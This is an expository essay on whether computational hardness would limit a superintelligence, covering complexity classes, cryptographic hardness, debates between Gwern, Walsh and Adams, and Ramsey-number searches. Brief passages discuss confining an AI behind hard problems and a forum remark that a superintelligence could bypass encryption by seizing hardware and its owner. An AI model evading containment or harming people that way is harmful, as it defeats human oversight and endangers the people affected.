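# Does computational hardness limit superintelligence? Arguments, tests and results on shortcuts to hard computations

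## What makes a computation hard, and what counts as a shortcut

Computational complexity theory studies how many steps a computer needs to solve a problem, and how that number grows as the problem gets larger. For some problems the number grows so quickly that no computer could finish a moderately large case, even though the problem can be stated exactly and a proposed answer can be checked within seconds. Modern encryption depends on such problems, and many others come up in scheduling, chip design and mathematics.

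The same problems are part of a dispute about superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than the best humans in practically every intellectual task. Some writers think computational hardness limits any computer, however clever its program. Others expect a sufficiently capable system to find fast methods that people have missed. How much hardness would limit such a system depends largely on why researchers call a given problem hard, and their reasons vary considerably between problems.

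### Specified computations and shortcuts

A task is a precisely specified computation if its statement defines exactly what the input is and which outputs are correct, so scoring the result requires no judgement. Multiplying two numbers meets this definition, unlike writing a good novel.

In a well-known story, a schoolteacher asked the class of the young Carl Friedrich Gauss to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Working term by term takes 99 additions. Gauss instead paired 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which gives fifty pairs that each sum to 101, for a total of 5,050. The general formula for the sum from 1 to n, n(n + 1)/2, takes one addition, one multiplication and one halving whatever the value of n. A computer that made a billion additions a second would need about 3 × 10^13 years to add the numbers from 1 to 10^30 term by term, but a person could find the sum on paper with the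 formula.

The formula is a shortcut, meaning a method that gets the correct answer in far fewer steps than the best method known before. Randomised methods can also count if the chance of a wrong answer is negligible. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that a few repetitions can push that chance below the chance of a cosmic ray upsetting the hardware. Accepting a roughly correct answer does not count, because it replaces the computation with an easier one. Avoiding the computation altogether does not count either. Gwern lists ways in which the US National Security Agency has obtained encrypted data, and many of them, such as intercepting computers, stealing keys and exploiting software bugs, do not require solving the mathematical problem behind the encryption.

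### Polynomial time, exponential time, P and NP

Complexity theorists measure running time against the size of the input, which is roughly the number of symbols needed to write it down. A number with d digits can be almost as large as 10^d, so each added digit multiplies the work of term-by-term addition by about ten. With Gauss's formula, most of the work is multiplying two numbers of about d digits, which takes about d² small steps by the school method.

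An algorithm's running time is exponential if it multiplies by a constant with each added unit of input size, and polynomial if it grows as a fixed power of the size. On a computer that makes a billion steps a second, a method that needs n³ steps handles an input of size 100 in a thousandth of a second. A method that needs 2^n steps takes 13 days at size 50 and about 4 × 10^13 years at size 100. Theorists therefore use polynomial time as a rough marker of what is feasible, although a polynomial method that needed n^100 steps would be too slow to use.

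P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers come with short certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to decide whether a round trip can visit every place in a set without exceeding a given distance. Any such trip certifies a "yes". Finding one by exhaustive search, which means trying every possible answer until one passes the check, soon becomes impractical as the number of places grows. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* gives the example of a day of errands, where ten stops can be ordered in more than 3 million ways and fifteen in more than a trillion.

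Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, and it was still open in early December 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026). The travelling salesman problem is NP-complete, meaning that it belongs to NP and that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. 3-SAT is also NP-complete. Its input is a list of conditions, each involving at most three on/off switches, and the task is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies every condition. The wider term "NP-hard" covers any problem at least as hard as these, whether or not its answers are easy to check.

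Finding the shortest round trip is NP-hard, and it is not easy to check that a given trip is the shortest. On 18 March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. Adding up its length was trivial, but other researchers took until May 2004 to prove that no shorter tour existed. According to Eurasia Review, the proof took the equivalent of about 85 years of work by a single computer of the time.

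### Worst cases and typical cases

The definition of P concerns the worst case, the hardest input of each size. A typical random input may be much easier. Quicksort, a common sorting method, takes about n² steps on its worst inputs but about n log n on typical ones, and it is usually faster than methods with better worst cases. The gap is wider for satisfiability with conditions of any length. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT whose remarks appear in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, says that programs solve such problems all the time in practice, but that nobody knows a method significantly faster than 2^n for the worst inputs.

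Average-case hardness needs a careful definition. Suppose an algorithm takes n steps on all inputs of size n except a fraction 1/2^n of them, on which it takes 2^n steps. Its mean running time is about n + 1, but a second program that takes the square of the algorithm's time on each input has a mean above 2^n. To avoid this problem, Leonid Levin called a running time T polynomial on average if, for some fixed ε > 0, the mean of T^ε over inputs of size n grows no faster than n. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, interprets this as a balance between difficulty and rarity, in which someone drawing inputs at random needs at least some fixed power of T in time to find one that takes the solver T steps.

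Encryption needs average-case hardness, because a cipher with a few strong keys and many weak ones protects almost nobody. For other uses, neither worst-case nor average-case hardness is a perfect measure, because the inputs that arise in practice are seldom the worst ones and rarely follow a distribution that anyone can write down.

### Asymptotic cost and concrete cost

Statements such as "grows as n²" describe asymptotic complexity, which is how the number of steps grows as inputs become very large. They leave out constant multipliers. Concrete complexity is the number of steps at the input sizes people use, where those constants can matter more than the growth rate.

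Sorting networks, which are fixed arrangements of comparisons that run partly in parallel, are an extreme case. A network that Ken Batcher designed in the 1960s sorts n items in a number of rounds proportional to (log n)². In 1983 Miklós Ajtai, János Komlós and Endre Szemerédi found one that needs only a multiple of log n rounds, which is asymptotically the best possible. But its constant is so large that Donald Knuth judged Batcher's network the better choice for any list that would fit in the combined memory of the world's computers. Richard Lipton and Ken Regan named such methods galactic algorithms, because they are asymptotically faster but only overtake other methods at sizes too large ever to arise. Some do lead to practical methods later. Low-density parity-check codes, which correct errors in transmitted data, were too demanding for the computers of the 1960s and are now used in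 ordinary wireless equipment.

### Three grades of hardness

Researchers call a computation hard when they have proved that no fast method exists, when they have proved this assuming an unproven conjecture, or when a long series of attempts to find a fast method has failed. For almost all the hard computations that matter in practice, the claim of hardness rests on a conjecture or on failed attempts.

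#### Proven hardness

A lower bound is a proof that no method can use fewer than a stated number of steps. The best-known one is for sorting by comparisons. A list of n items can arrive in n! different orders, and k comparisons with two possible outcomes each can tell apart at most 2^k of them. Any such method therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is close to n log₂ n for long lists. Ten items can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, so 21 comparisons are not always enough to sort them.

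No superintelligence could sort ten items with fewer comparisons than the proven minimum, but it might not need to compare them. Radix sort puts numbers into piles by one digit at a time and never compares two numbers. For numbers of fixed length, its running time grows in proportion to how many there are. The proof remains correct because it covers only methods that sort by making comparisons, and any other lower bound is likewise limited to methods that use the operations it assumes.

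Other proofs cover every possible program. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for all programs and inputs, whether a given program eventually stops. If such a decider existed, one could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses the decider to check whether that program stops when given its own text. D then runs forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Given its own text, D would stop exactly when it does not stop, so the decider cannot exist. A reader of the blog Computational Complexity (2026) cited this result against the remark that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to exclude infinitely many algorithms, since Turing's argument already excludes infinitely many at once.

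In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns added a clock to this construction and showed that computers given sufficiently more time can solve strictly more problems, a result called the time hierarchy theorem. It follows that some problems can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time. One is deciding whether a given program stops within N steps, where N is written in ordinary digits. The proof doesn't depend on any conjecture, so the limit would apply to a superintelligence too. But it applies to methods that must work for every program, and particular programs may still have shortcuts.

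Claude Shannon showed by a counting argument that almost every yes-or-no function of n bits requires a circuit of nearly exponential size, because there are far more functions than small circuits. His argument doesn't show whether any particular function is one of the hard ones.

#### Conditional hardness

An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time solution unless P=NP. Popular accounts often omit this condition. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard* describes timetabling and packing as problems that fundamentally resist efficient solution, and only later adds "unless P=NP".

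Most complexity theorists believe that P differs from NP. In *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, Scott Aaronson argues that the hypothesis has passed severe tests it would have had little chance of passing if it were false. Researchers have shown tens of thousands of problems to be NP-complete, from airline scheduling to protein folding, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them. No one has found such a method, which is strong evidence that P differs from NP, but this evidence is limited to what people have managed to find.

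In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that the worst cases of 3-SAT take exponential time in the number of switches, whatever the method. It is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, and hundreds of later papers derived limits from it. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had found an algorithm that refutes ETH. Both companies published proofs that Lean, a program for checking mathematical deductions, had accepted. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the machine check of OpenAI's proof covers a slightly weaker bound than the paper claims, though that bound would still refute ETH. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams were helping to organise an independent review, which was still in progress in late November.

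If the proofs hold, AI systems will have found a faster method where many experts expected none to exist, though Williams had doubted the hypothesis for years. There appears to be no practical gain so far. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). This grows more slowly than any exponential but faster than any polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. Earlier methods for 3-SAT run in about 1.31^n steps. If Aaronson's formula is taken literally, with every hidden constant set to 1, the new algorithm becomes faster only at around a million switches, where either method would need more than 10^100,000 steps. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's own paper, the result implies nothing about solving formulas in practice.

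New proofs can also make it more certain that a computation is hard. On 23 November 2026 the same two companies published claimed proofs that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP about computing polynomials by addition and multiplication. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three separately built checking programs accepted Anthropic's proof. Anthropic acknowledged at publication that no human mathematician had yet checked it. A correct proof would settle an important conjecture about hardness but not P versus NP, because a program that only has to find one short tour need not compute a polynomial that encodes all of them.

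#### Assumed hardness

The hardness behind encryption has even less support from theory. Factoring, or splitting a large number into its prime factors, is not known to be NP-hard, and neither is breaking any standard cipher. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle whether either is hard in practice, since it would concern worst cases and encryption needs typical cases to be hard. Impagliazzo wrote in 1995 that there was no theoretical reason why factoring should be intractable. People believed it was hard because no good method was known after twenty years of intense research, though existing methods had improved greatly over that time.

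Confidence that a problem is hard can end abruptly. SIKE, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, passed the early rounds of evaluation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2022 researchers published an attack that broke it in about an hour on a standard PC (AI Frontiers, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, 2026). The problem behind SIKE had never been as hard as its designers supposed, and showing this did not require refuting a famous conjecture.

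### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Because so much remains unproven, Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, all consistent with what mathematicians knew in 1995. To show how they differ, he imagined the teacher in the Gauss story trying to take revenge by setting problems that Gauss could not solve.

- In Algorithmica, P equals NP, or something just as useful holds. Any answer that a computer can check quickly it can also find quickly, so Gauss always wins and no code is safe.
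- In Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case and easy on average. Hard cases exist, but the teacher might need a week to find one that would occupy Gauss for more than a day.
- In Pessiland, hard cases are easy to produce, but there are no one-way functions, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The teacher can stump Gauss only with problems that he cannot answer himself, and encryption is still impossible.
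- In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist, so the teacher can set hard problems whose answers he knows. People who already share a secret key can communicate privately, but strangers cannot agree on a key over a public line.
- In Cryptomania, strangers can do that too, by public-key encryption. The teacher could arrange, by talking aloud in class, that every pupil except Gauss knows the answer.

Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was the closest to the real world, but called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". According to AI Frontiers, cryptographers and complexity theorists broadly agree that the real world is either Minicrypt or Cryptomania. Functions that scramble their input and seem hard to reverse are easy to invent and very diverse, so it would be surprising if all of them could be reversed quickly. Public-key encryption needs much more mathematical structure, which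 attackers can exploit, and only a few constructions provide it.

Impagliazzo supposed, as one of his simplifying assumptions, that if a fast algorithm exists, the inhabitants know it. This assumption matters more to the question of superintelligence than any single world he describes, because real people may live in Algorithmica without having noticed. No amount of intelligence can create a fast algorithm where none exists, but a superintelligence might find one that people have overlooked. Nobody knows how many such algorithms there are, and the proven lower bounds exclude very few of the interesting ones.

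### The arithmetic of scale

Cryptographers measure the difficulty of an attack by its work factor, the number of basic operations it needs, written as a power of two. A cipher with a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A thousand of the largest supercomputers could try about 10^21 keys per second if each arithmetic operation tested one key. At that rate, trying every key would take about 10^10 years, somewhat less than the age of the universe. A shortcut that halved the exponent would leave 2^64 trials, which would take about 0.02 seconds.

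| Trials needed | Time at 10^21 a second | Time on hardware a thousand times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2^128 | 11 billion years | 11 million years |
| 2^126 | 2.7 billion years | 2.7 million years |
| 2^100 | 40 years | 15 days |
| 2^80 | 20 minutes | 1.2 seconds |
| 2^64 | 0.02 seconds | 0.00002 seconds |

A thousandfold gain in hardware speed offsets about ten units in the exponent. To match the shortcut from 2^128 to 2^64, hardware would have to improve by a factor of 1.8 × 10^19. The table also shows that a genuine shortcut can make no practical difference. A method that needs a quarter of the trials, 2^126 instead of 2^128, would count as a discovery in cryptography but leave messages effectively as safe as before.

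Physics also limits the hardware. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. If each trial erased a single bit, 2^128 trials would use at least 10^18 joules, close to the yearly electricity consumption of the United Kingdom. Real trials erase thousands of bits, and present chips use far more than the minimum energy for each one. For a 256-bit key, the minimum is about 3 × 10^56 joules, more than a trillion times the energy the Sun will give off in its lifetime. Computers that erase nothing could in principle use less energy than Landauer's minimum, but they would still have to make every trial.

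## The argument that hardness limits superintelligence, and the replies

Trying every key of a cipher takes the same number of trials whoever, or whatever, wrote the program. Some writers have built a general argument about superintelligence on facts of this kind. It runs as follows:

1. Some problems are intractable for every computer, meaning that no program can solve large cases of them in a usable time.
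2. A superintelligence would be a computer running a program.
3. The powers that people hope for or fear from a superintelligence depend on solving large cases of such problems.
4. Its powers would therefore be limited, and would not greatly exceed human ones.

The last step contains two claims. Hardly anyone disputes that a superintelligence would have limits, but the claim that those limits lie close to human ones also requires assuming that people are already near the best that any computer can do.

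Gwern reconstructs a longer version in eight steps from essays by the technologist Ramez Naam and by Nathan Myhrvold, formerly of Microsoft. In this version, most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse, so any agent can solve only small cases. The best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals, so it earns only slightly greater rewards and makes little difference to the world in the long run. Naam's example is computational chemistry, which remains difficult even though a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s.

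### Limits on approximation

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, gives a short version of the argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He argues against a technological singularity, in which a machine redesigns itself and its intelligence then grows exponentially. He points out that exponential growth in performance is too slow to keep up with algorithms whose computing requirements grow faster than exponentially, and that no amount of growth makes an undecidable problem decidable.

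He accepts that complexity theory is largely about worst cases and that much of AI relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that work well on the cases that arise. But he argues that heuristics have fundamental limits too, and that there will be problems a superhuman intelligence cannot solve well, "even approximately".

Some theorems support him. In one version of 3-SAT, each condition involves exactly three different switches, and only one of their eight possible settings violates it. Setting every switch by a coin toss therefore satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to beat seven-eighths by any fixed margin, even when all the conditions can be satisfied together.

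Some versions of other problems are easier to approximate. If the distances in a travelling salesman problem can be arbitrary numbers, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a trip within any fixed multiple of the shortest, again unless P = NP. But if the places are points on a flat map, methods that Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell published in the 1990s get within any chosen percentage of the shortest trip in polynomial time. Walsh is therefore right that approximating a solution can be as hard as finding an exact one, but this has to be proved separately for each problem, and the theorems concern guarantees that must hold on every input.

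Walsh's conclusion is also weaker than the fourth step above. He predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and used complexity only to argue that its intelligence would not grow exponentially.

### Hardness in place of intelligence

Keith Adams, who was at Facebook's AI laboratory when it started in 2013, goes further in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026) and proposes that debates about AI safety should be about hardness instead of intelligence. He argues that nobody can prove theorems about the limits of "intelligence" because the word has no technical definition. "Hard" has one, and it describes problems rather than the systems that try to solve them, so a proof that a problem is hard covers every algorithm that any mind could devise.

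He concludes from this that people who want to confine an AI should base the obstacles on hard problems, as cryptographers do. He also concludes that, even if nobody does this, hard problems are common enough in ordinary tasks to constrain an AI much as they constrain people.

Adams describes complexity theory as "settled theorems", but his argument depends on P ≠ NP, which he acknowledges is unproven. One of his examples, the knapsack problem, also shows how little NP-hardness can matter. The task is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. Finding the best set is NP-hard, but a polynomial-time method can find a set whose value is within 1%, or any other chosen percentage, of the best. An AI that loaded cargo planes this way would lose almost no value.

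Using hard problems to contain an AI also works only if the AI has to solve them to get out. Encryption meets this condition when an attacker has only the encrypted message, but an attacker who can steal the key doesn't need to solve the hard problem.

### Typical cases, rough answers and substitute problems

Gwern makes several replies, which succeed against different parts of the argument. One is that real tasks are seldom worst cases. For example, researchers have found provably shortest routes through as many as 85,900 places. In a 2012 paper that Gwern quotes, Jussi Rintanen turned a satellite-planning task into a satisfiability problem with about 20 million true-or-false variables and 70 million conditions. There are about 2^20,000,000 ways to set that many variables, far too many to search exhaustively. Rintanen's planner took 14.5 seconds to find a valid setting, not counting the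 time to translate the task.

Such programs succeed because planning tasks have a lot of structure, and one decision often settles thousands of others. Their success is good evidence against the claim that most useful tasks are intractable, but it isn't evidence about encryption, because cryptographers choose keys at random so that attackers have no such structure to use.

Another reply is that a nearly optimal answer is often good enough. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 places that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. For a delivery company, that is as good as a perfect answer. But some answers are useless unless they are exactly right. Decrypting a well-encrypted message with a key that has 127 of its 128 bits correct produces gibberish, which doesn't reveal that the key was nearly right.

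Gwern also suggests changing the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but its owners can paint lines on the floor. A saying usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann applies the same idea to nature, claiming that people will predict stable processes and control unstable ones. This is a strong objection to the third step of the argument, since few things people want from a superintelligence are themselves computations. Someone who wants fewer storm deaths can build better shelters without an exact forecast. Changing the problem fails only if the task is the computation itself, such as finding the prime factors of a particular number.

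### Speed, hardware and small advantages

The number of steps needed to solve a problem can grow equally fast for two agents even if one runs each step thousands of times faster. Gwern argues that better code and specialised chips could let an AI double the size of the problems it solves, or multiply it by ten or more. It could also acquire more hardware. How much these improvements would help depends on how fast the number of steps grows with problem size. The table gives the largest problem size n that can be solved in 10^18 steps, and in a thousand and a million times as many.

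| Steps needed | 10^18 steps | A thousand times more | A million times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 1 billion | 32 billion | 1 trillion |
| n³ | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| 1.31^n | 153 | 179 | 204 |
| 2^n | 59 | 69 | 79 |
| n! | 19 | 21 | 24 |

Gwern is right about problems where the required computation grows polynomially with size, and may even be understating the effect. If the required computation is 2^n, a million times more computing power raises the largest solvable n by only about 20. Running a million copies of an AI on the same search is equivalent to using a million times more hardware, so it also adds only about 20.

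Gwern replies that small advantages can have large consequences, particularly in competition. He compares Magnus Carlsen, whose peak chess rating was about 2882, with Komodo, a program rated 3358 in 2016. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Small advantages also accumulate over time, as when an investor earns 1% a year more than everyone else.

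He quotes a similar point from Scott Aaronson, that robots could defeat humanity without solving NP problems in polynomial time, as long as their imperfect heuristics were better than human ones. This seems to be the strongest reply to the claim that if an AI's powers are limited, they must be near human level, because it holds even if every problem believed hard really is hard. But it applies only to contests. A search through 2^128 keys has no opponent to outplay, and doubling its speed still leaves it infeasible.

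Finally, the conjectures behind hardness might be false. Gwern ranks this as the least important of his objections to the claim that most tasks are NP-hard. The claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 may turn out to be an example, but it has had no practical benefit so far.

### General methods and single cases

A post on the forum LessWrong, *10 quick takes about AGI*, objects that complexity theorems are about fully general, deterministic methods. A particular case of an NP-hard problem might have a regularity that makes it easy, or the AI might find a way to avoid having to solve it. The post concludes that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI systems or people can do.

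The premise is correct. Worst-case complexity is not even defined for a single input, because for any one input there is a short program that prints the right answer. The theorems limit only methods that must work for numbers of every size, and they give no minimum time for factoring one particular number.

However, this conclusion does not follow. If a problem is hard on average, by definition no efficient method solves more than a small fraction of its random cases. Someone who draws a case at random can therefore be confident that it has no regularity an attacker could use. Cryptographers use this reasoning to justify confidence in a single key from a general claim about the cipher, although that claim is unproven. Allowing randomised methods probably makes little difference, since most theorists expect that any problem these methods solve in polynomial time can also be solved deterministically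 in polynomial time.

In the comments, the post's author accepts that some ciphers are probably unbreakable even for a superintelligence, but doubts that this would protect anyone, because a system that cannot find the key to someone's bitcoin wallet might still be able to take apart the computer and its owner.

### Problems that are hard in theory and in practice

A complexity theorist who answered Gwern in an online discussion granted that constant factors, average cases and unproven assumptions are all valid objections, but argued that many problems are hard in practice and also have theoretical reasons to be hard. Long-range prediction of chaotic systems is one example. Airline scheduling is another. Most exact formulations of the problem are NP-hard, and airlines spend heavily on heuristics that probably miss the best schedule.

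The theorist also rejected the idea that natural problems are easier than cryptographic ones. A cipher must be hard for an attacker but easy for anyone with the key, and few constructions are both. A problem that arises in nature or business doesn't have to be easy for anyone, so it can be much harder than a cipher. This is plausible for exact answers but less clear for useful ones, given how close the world tour came to the optimum.

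To show that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, the theorist imagined two people whose devices were connected by a wire and could only edit and encrypt text. No one could read their messages without breaking the encryption or getting hold of a device. Gwern replied that real implementations have flaws and that attackers do get hold of devices.

By this stage the two agreed on most of the facts. Both expected an AI to outperform people on hard problems without solving them perfectly, and Gwern did not expect it to find a modern cipher's key by exhaustive search. They disagreed about whether the problems that remained unsolved would protect anything important.

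### Shortcuts that exist and shortcuts that people know

*The Structure of Opacity* (2025) takes a position between the two sides. It argues that a superintelligence would find the shortcuts that exist but could not create ones that don't, and often could not tell in advance whether a shortcut existed. It would be very strong on questions that need a better idea, but other questions need data that nobody recorded, or a simulation that has to run step by step. In the essay's view, the lack of a known shortcut for most hard problems usually reflects only what is known so far, because proofs that no shortcut exists are rare.

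The essay's assumption that a superintelligence would find every shortcut that exists is too generous, because finding an algorithm is itself a search. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a method that runs every possible program side by side, gives a program of L bits about 1/2^L of the time, and checks each output. On any problem whose answers are easy to check, this method is slower than the best possible program by only a constant factor. In this sense people already have an optimal algorithm for factoring. But the constant is about 2^L, so if the best program is 1,000 bits long, Levin's method takes about 2^1000 times as long. A superintelligence would need a much better method for finding good programs, and nobody knows how many of the existing shortcuts any such method could find.

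Most of the dispute therefore depends on how far the best known algorithm for a given problem is from the best possible one. If the gap is small, a superintelligence would need nearly as much computation as people do, and could finish sooner only with faster hardware. If the gap is large, some computations that now look impossible may be easy.

Known methods for sorting by comparisons nearly match a proven lower bound, so there is almost no room for improvement. For factoring, the room for improvement could be enormous, because no existing proof rules out a method that factors numbers about as fast as computers multiply them.

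Experts have been wrong before about how fast a computation can be done. Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps, as the school method does, partly because people had multiplied for thousands of years without finding anything faster. In 1960 a student named Anatoly Karatsuba heard him present the conjecture, and within about a week found a method that takes about n^1.585 steps. The thousands of years were poor evidence that no faster method existed, since hardly anyone had been looking for one. Specialists' failure to find a fast method after decades of deliberate attempts, as with factoring, is better evidence but still not proof.

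### Erdős's aliens and the Ramsey numbers

The mathematician Paul Erdős used to illustrate extreme difficulty with a story, recorded by his colleague Joel Spencer. Aliens far more powerful than humanity land on Earth and threaten to destroy it unless people tell them the value of R(5,5). Erdős said humanity should put all its computers and mathematicians to work finding it, but should try to destroy the aliens if they ask for R(6,6) instead.

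R(5,5) and R(6,6) are Ramsey numbers. If every two points in a set are joined by a red or blue link, R(r, s) is the smallest number of points that guarantees r points joined entirely by red links or s points joined entirely by blue ones, however the links are coloured. Ge, Jayasooriya and colleagues (2022), in *Study of Exoo's Lower Bound for Ramsey number R(5,5)*, explain the idea by asking how many people a group needs to guarantee three who all know each other or three who are all strangers.

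The answer, R(3,3), is 6. Any one of six people either knows at least three of the others or is a stranger to at least three. Suppose one of the six, Anna, knows three. If any two of those three know each other, they and Anna all know one another, and if no two do, the three are mutual strangers. The same reasoning works if Anna is a stranger to three. Five people are too few, because they could sit at a round table where each knows only the two people beside them.

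*A Formal Proof of R(4,5)=25* (2024) lists R(4,4) as 18, but nobody knows R(5,5). In 1989, Geoffrey Exoo found a colouring of 42 points with no single-coloured group of five, so R(5,5) is at least 43. A computer can check his colouring almost instantly by going through all 850,668 groups of five points.

Proving that R(5,5) is exactly 43 requires showing that no such colouring exists for 43 points. The points have 43 × 42 / 2 = 903 links between them, so there are 2^903 colourings, or about 7 × 10^271. Many of these are the same colouring with the points renumbered, but counting those only once still leaves more than 10^219. Checking them at 10^21 a second would take more than 10^190 years.

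Mathematicians have narrowed the range without checking every colouring. A short argument shows that R(5,5) is at most 50. Take any point in a colouring that has no single-coloured group of five, and consider the points joined to it by red links. They cannot include four points all joined to each other by red links, since those four and the original point would make a red group of five. They cannot include a blue group of five either. Since R(4,5) is 25, there are at most 24 of these points. The same limit applies to the points joined to the original by blue links, so the colouring has at most 1 + 24 + 24 = 49 points.

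Brendan McKay and Stanisław Radziszowski later reduced the bound to 49, and Angeltveit and McKay (2017) reduced it to 48 in *R(5,5) ≤ 48*. For the 2017 result, Angeltveit and McKay listed all 352,366 possible arrangements of 24 red neighbours. A computer then tried to fit overlapping pairs of these arrangements together, using about 2 trillion operations, and found no way to complete a colouring of 48 points.

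Angeltveit and McKay (2024), in *R(5,5) ≤ 46*, could not repeat this for 46 points, because a point may then have as few as 21 red neighbours, and these have about 5.6 × 10^17 possible arrangements. Instead, they used an equation that compares, for each point, the number of red links among its red neighbours with the number among its blue neighbours, and corrects for how many red neighbours it has. The results must add up to zero over the whole colouring, but on 46 points every point contributes at least 1 unless its red or blue neighbours have unusually many links of that same colour among themselves.

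Any valid colouring must therefore contain some of these exceptional points, and the paper reports only about 376,000 exceptional arrangements. A computer search for ways to join the relevant pairs found none. The work took about 30 years of processor time, and a second check with independent programs took about 50 more.

R(5,5) is therefore 43, 44, 45 or 46. The figure of 2^903 is almost useless as a measure of how hard it was to get this far, because the proofs never examined most of the colourings. But narrowing the range further may be much harder. Angeltveit and McKay believe that lowering the upper bound again will need new theory, because their present method would take too much computer time.

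Most specialists expect the answer to be 43. Researchers know 656 valid colourings of 42 points, and long searches for one of 43 points have failed. Angeltveit and McKay also report unpublished work showing that any undiscovered colouring of 42 points would share no 37-point portion with any of the 656. A program that just printed "43" would probably satisfy the aliens, but nobody can yet prove that 43 is right.

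R(6,6) is much further from being known. As of 2024, mathematicians knew only that it lay between 102 and 160. Even 102 points have 5,151 links, which can be coloured in about 10^1550 ways. General theorems do not help at this size. Wigderson's *Upper bounds on diagonal Ramsey numbers* recounts how Erdős and George Szekeres proved that 4^k points always suffice for R(k,k), and how almost 90 years passed before mathematicians improved this to 3.993^k. When k is 6, 4^k is 4,096, which is far above the known upper bound of 160.

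AI systems have recently raised some of the lower bounds listed in *Small Ramsey Numbers* (Radziszowski, 1994), a survey that its author still updates. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2026) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites search programs and keeps the better ones. It raised nine bounds by between 1 and 6. Each program seemed to work only for the Ramsey number it had evolved for, which suggests separate successes more than a general shortcut.

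In *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers*, Cremer (2026) then raised the lower bound on R(6,8) from 134 to 135 and the lower bound on R(8,10) from 343 to 345. Under his guidance, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote and ran programs that added points to published colourings and then removed the forbidden groups this created. The first improvement to the R(8,10) bound took less than two hours. Two independently written programs checked each final colouring exhaustively within seconds. The best upper bounds Cremer cites are 423 for R(6,8) and 4,402 for R(8,10), so both values remain very uncertain.

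None of these results changes the bounds on R(5,5) or R(6,6). They all raise lower bounds, for which a single example is enough. Nagda and colleagues note that improving an upper bound takes a fundamentally different approach, because one has to prove that no example exists. If R(5,5) is 43, no system, however intelligent, can find a valid colouring of 43 points. To establish the value, it would have to prove that none exists, and nobody knows how long the shortest such proof is.

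## Chess, Go, protein folding and weather: solving an easier problem instead

Programs now play chess and Go far better than any person, and others predict the shapes of proteins and next week's weather. The exact problem behind each task remains unsolved. The programs solve an easier one instead, much as Gwern's warehouse owners paint lines on the floor, so their success doesn't show that AI gets past computational hardness. A chess player will never notice the substitution, but it has let very weak opponents beat the best Go programs.

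### Solving a game and playing it well

Chess, checkers and Go involve no chance and no hidden information, so every position has a definite value, which is the result if both sides play perfectly. Solving a game means proving the value of its starting position and finding a strategy that guarantees it. In principle, one can do this by working backwards from finished games, because a position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent.

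In the early 1980s, Aviezri Fraenkel, David Lichtenstein and John Robson proved that this problem, for n × n versions of chess, checkers and Go with a simple rule against repetition, is as hard as any that computers can solve in exponential time. The time hierarchy theorem then implies that no polynomial-time method works for boards of every size. This sets no minimum time for standard-size boards, where the practical obstacle is the number of positions.

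Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. Schaeffer (2007) led the effort to solve it, which began in 1989, and later called the attempt naive given the computers of the time. Dozens of machines worked on it almost continuously until *Science* published *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), which announced that perfect play leads to a draw. Schaeffer's team tabulated every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start until the relevant lines of play reached positions in the table. This took around 10^14 calculations, or one for every five million positions, because once the search finds a reply that holds the draw, it can ignore the alternatives.

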